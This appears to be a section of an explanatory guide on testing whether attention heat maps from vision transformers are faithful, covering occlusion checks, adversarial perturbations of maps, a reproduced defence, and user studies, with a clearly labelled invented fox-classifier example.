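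Passing this test means little by itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it the bare minimum for an explanation method. The result can also depend on the images used. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed once the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Cedro and Chlebus (2026) found in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* that pretraining usually made maps depend more on the learned weights, but didn't consistently make them match object outlines better.

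The test is also too coarse to detect subtler differences between models. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares an ordinary vision transformer with one trained to rely on the image regions that people find important. The training changed the model's gradient maps a lot, but the two models' rollout maps matched human importance maps about equally well (correlations of 0.393 and 0.38).

### Check 6: cover the bright patches, then others

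One check is to hide the ten brightest patches and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls, then do the same with ten patches in each of about 20 other places. If the bright patches form one connected area, the comparison areas should have the same shape, because ten scattered patches damage an image differently from one block.

The check fails if the drop for the bright patches lies within the range of the others. In that case, the overlay is no evidence that these patches drove the output. They may still contain useful information that the model can also get from elsewhere in the image, and hiding them together with the area that caused the largest drop can test for this. If the bright patches cause a larger drop than all 20 comparisons, the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 21.

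The way patches are hidden can decide the result. When Poolpol and colleagues covered patches with black squares, the test failed to separate real maps from random ones. The squares had a value of −10 after normalisation, which is outside the range of any test scan. Filling patches with the darkest value of the same scan worked better, with deletion scores (lower is better) of 0.323 for Grad-CAM and 0.476 for a random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider blocking attention to the hidden patches the most principled choice. With that method, last-layer attention scored 0.138 and a random order 0.173, counting only the first 30% of patches removed. Cedro and Chlebus replaced each patch with the patch at the same position in another image, which at least keeps the pixels realistic.

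### Small changes that move the map

Someone who can edit an image can change its overlay without visibly changing the image. Hu, Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* with an attack that changes each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range, in ten small steps. In their examples, the bright area moves to the wrong part of the picture.

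*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* proposed a defence that adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and then runs the classifier. The paper tested the defence by measuring how well maps from attacked images matched the outlines of objects. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment. The table gives the mean overlap with the outlines (mIoU) for a ViT under attack.

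| Map | Hu and colleagues | Kurek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| last-layer attention | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| the same method with the defence | 0.65 | 0.58 |

In the reproduction, the defence again helped Chefer and colleagues' method, but the undefended methods had different scores and ranked in a different order. In the original, each method beat the previous one by exactly 0.02. In the reproduction, rollout tied with Chefer and colleagues' method, and relevance propagation came last. The defence didn't help every map. For last-layer attention, it raised the overlap from 0.43 to 0.46 on the ViT but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.38 on DeiT.

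Kurek and colleagues never received the final code and worked from an outdated demonstration notebook. This may explain some of the differences. They found a counterexample to one of the paper's theorems and couldn't confirm another as stated, so they published corrected versions of both. They also object that the paper's definition of a "faithful" transformer only requires the map and the prediction to stay stable, which they would call robustness. The defence made some methods more than ten times slower.

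The attack does moderate damage on average. Chefer and colleagues reported an overlap of 0.62 for their method on unaltered images, which fell to 0.52 under attack in the reproduction. Grad-CAM's overlap hardly changed (0.41 and 0.42). But this kind of attack is designed to make the classifier wrong, and one aimed at the map itself could probably change it more. An overlay is therefore weak evidence when the image comes from someone with a motive to tamper with it, even if the overlay passes all six checks.

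### What people conclude from heat maps

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion even from a sound map. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) separates studies in which people answer questions about the image, such as whether a tumour is present, from those in which they answer questions about the AI, such as which class it will choose. Judging an overlay usually involves the second kind of question, but many medical studies use the first. Most of the evidence also comes from gradient-based heat maps, so it applies only indirectly to attention overlays.

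The best medical studies found little benefit from heat maps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons made the right diagnosis 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Of the decisions that the surgeons changed because of the explanations, 31% got worse. Clinicians in other studies in the review still rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy.

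A study's design can produce larger gains. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM heat maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Because the reading with heat maps always came second, part of the gain may come from seeing the same images again.

People also read more into a map than it shows. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians used an AI that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One map highlighted the eyes of a person with Noonan syndrome, and a medical expert said it emphasised their downward slant, a classic sign of the syndrome. But the map only marked a location, so the model could have responded to the slant, the eyelids, the colour of the iris or something else in that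 area.

Some studies measure only opinions. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether heat maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. A convincing but wrong map could score highly on both. In Hernandez and colleagues' study of ViT-Explainer, only six people took part, all computer science students. They gave the tool a usability score of 90 out of 100 and reported a low workload, but the study didn't test whether they drew correct conclusions from the attention overlays.

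*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a better design. Its 200 participants, from 21 countries, looked at heat maps on photographs with at least two different objects. They weren't told which object each map was for, and chose one of two objects or "none of them". This measures whether people can tell which object a map is for, but not whether the model used that object.

Even someone who reads overlays perfectly might gain little from them. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tests whether heat maps can reveal a classifier's mistakes, using 303,768 decisions per model from three sites. The researchers scored how strongly each map concentrated on a relevant part of the chest and added this score to an error detector based on the model's confidence. This never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing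 and 1 is perfect detection. For the convolutional network, concentrated maps were associated with correct answers at one hospital and with wrong answers at another.

### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. A conservation group uses a ViT-B/16 to sort photographs from automatic cameras. A draft report shows an overlay from head 7 of the last layer, in which a fox's tail is brightly lit, and states that the model recognises foxes by their tails. The tail covers 10 of the 196 patches.

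| Check | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. uniform weights and blob | brightest patch at 12 times the uniform weight; 54% of the patch weight on the tail, compared with 5% for a uniform map and 4% for a central blob | the head favours the tail |
| 2. every head | 3 of 12 heads favour the tail, 4 favour the grass, 5 have no clear pattern | the claim covers three heads at most |
| 3. shift by two patches | the bright area moves with the tail; rank correlation 0.88 | position doesn't explain the pattern |
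| 4. other class | same map for "jackal" | the map can't explain the choice of fox over jackal |
| 5. random weights | rank correlation 0.04 | the pattern comes from training |
| 6. covering patches | without the tail, the probability of "fox" falls from 0.94 to 0.90; 7 of 20 other areas of the same size cause a larger drop | the tail mattered no more than many other areas |

Covering the fox's face caused the largest drop, to 0.41. Covering the tail as well lowered the probability only to 0.40, so the tail doesn't seem to serve as a backup. The reviewer writes:

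> Three of the twelve heads in the last layer give the fox's tail much more weight than the rest of the image. This pattern follows the tail when the crop moves, and it depends on the trained weights. But the model is almost as confident without the tail, so the overlay doesn't support the claim that the model recognises foxes by their tails. The face matters far more in this photograph. Check 6 would need to be repeated on at least 100 photographs before the report could make that claim about foxes in general.

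### What the caption should state

Readers can't run any of these checks if they don't know how the picture came about. Kurek and colleagues had to guess several settings because the article and the notebook disagreed or left them out. The way a map looks may also affect what people conclude from it, but most user studies keep the drawing style fixed, according to *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024). A caption for the fox could read as follows, item by item:

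| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| model and input | ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on camera photographs; 224 by 224 pixels, 14 by 14 patches |
| layer | 12 of 12 |
| head or combination | head 7 of 12, chosen because it shows the tail most clearly |
| direction | weights that the class token gives to the patches |
| scaling | divided by the maximum, which is 12 times the uniform weight; drawn in blocks without smoothing |
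| outliers | none clipped; no registers; the patches hold 70% of the class token's attention |
| choice of images | one of 100 test photographs, chosen for its clear map |

The last item is the easiest to leave out and often the most informative. For most of its datasets, *qZACH-ViT* prints one example chosen with a fixed random seed, and states that these examples aren't the best cases and include wrong predictions. If the fox's caption included the fact that both the head and the photograph were chosen for their looks, readers would know to treat the figure as an illustration.
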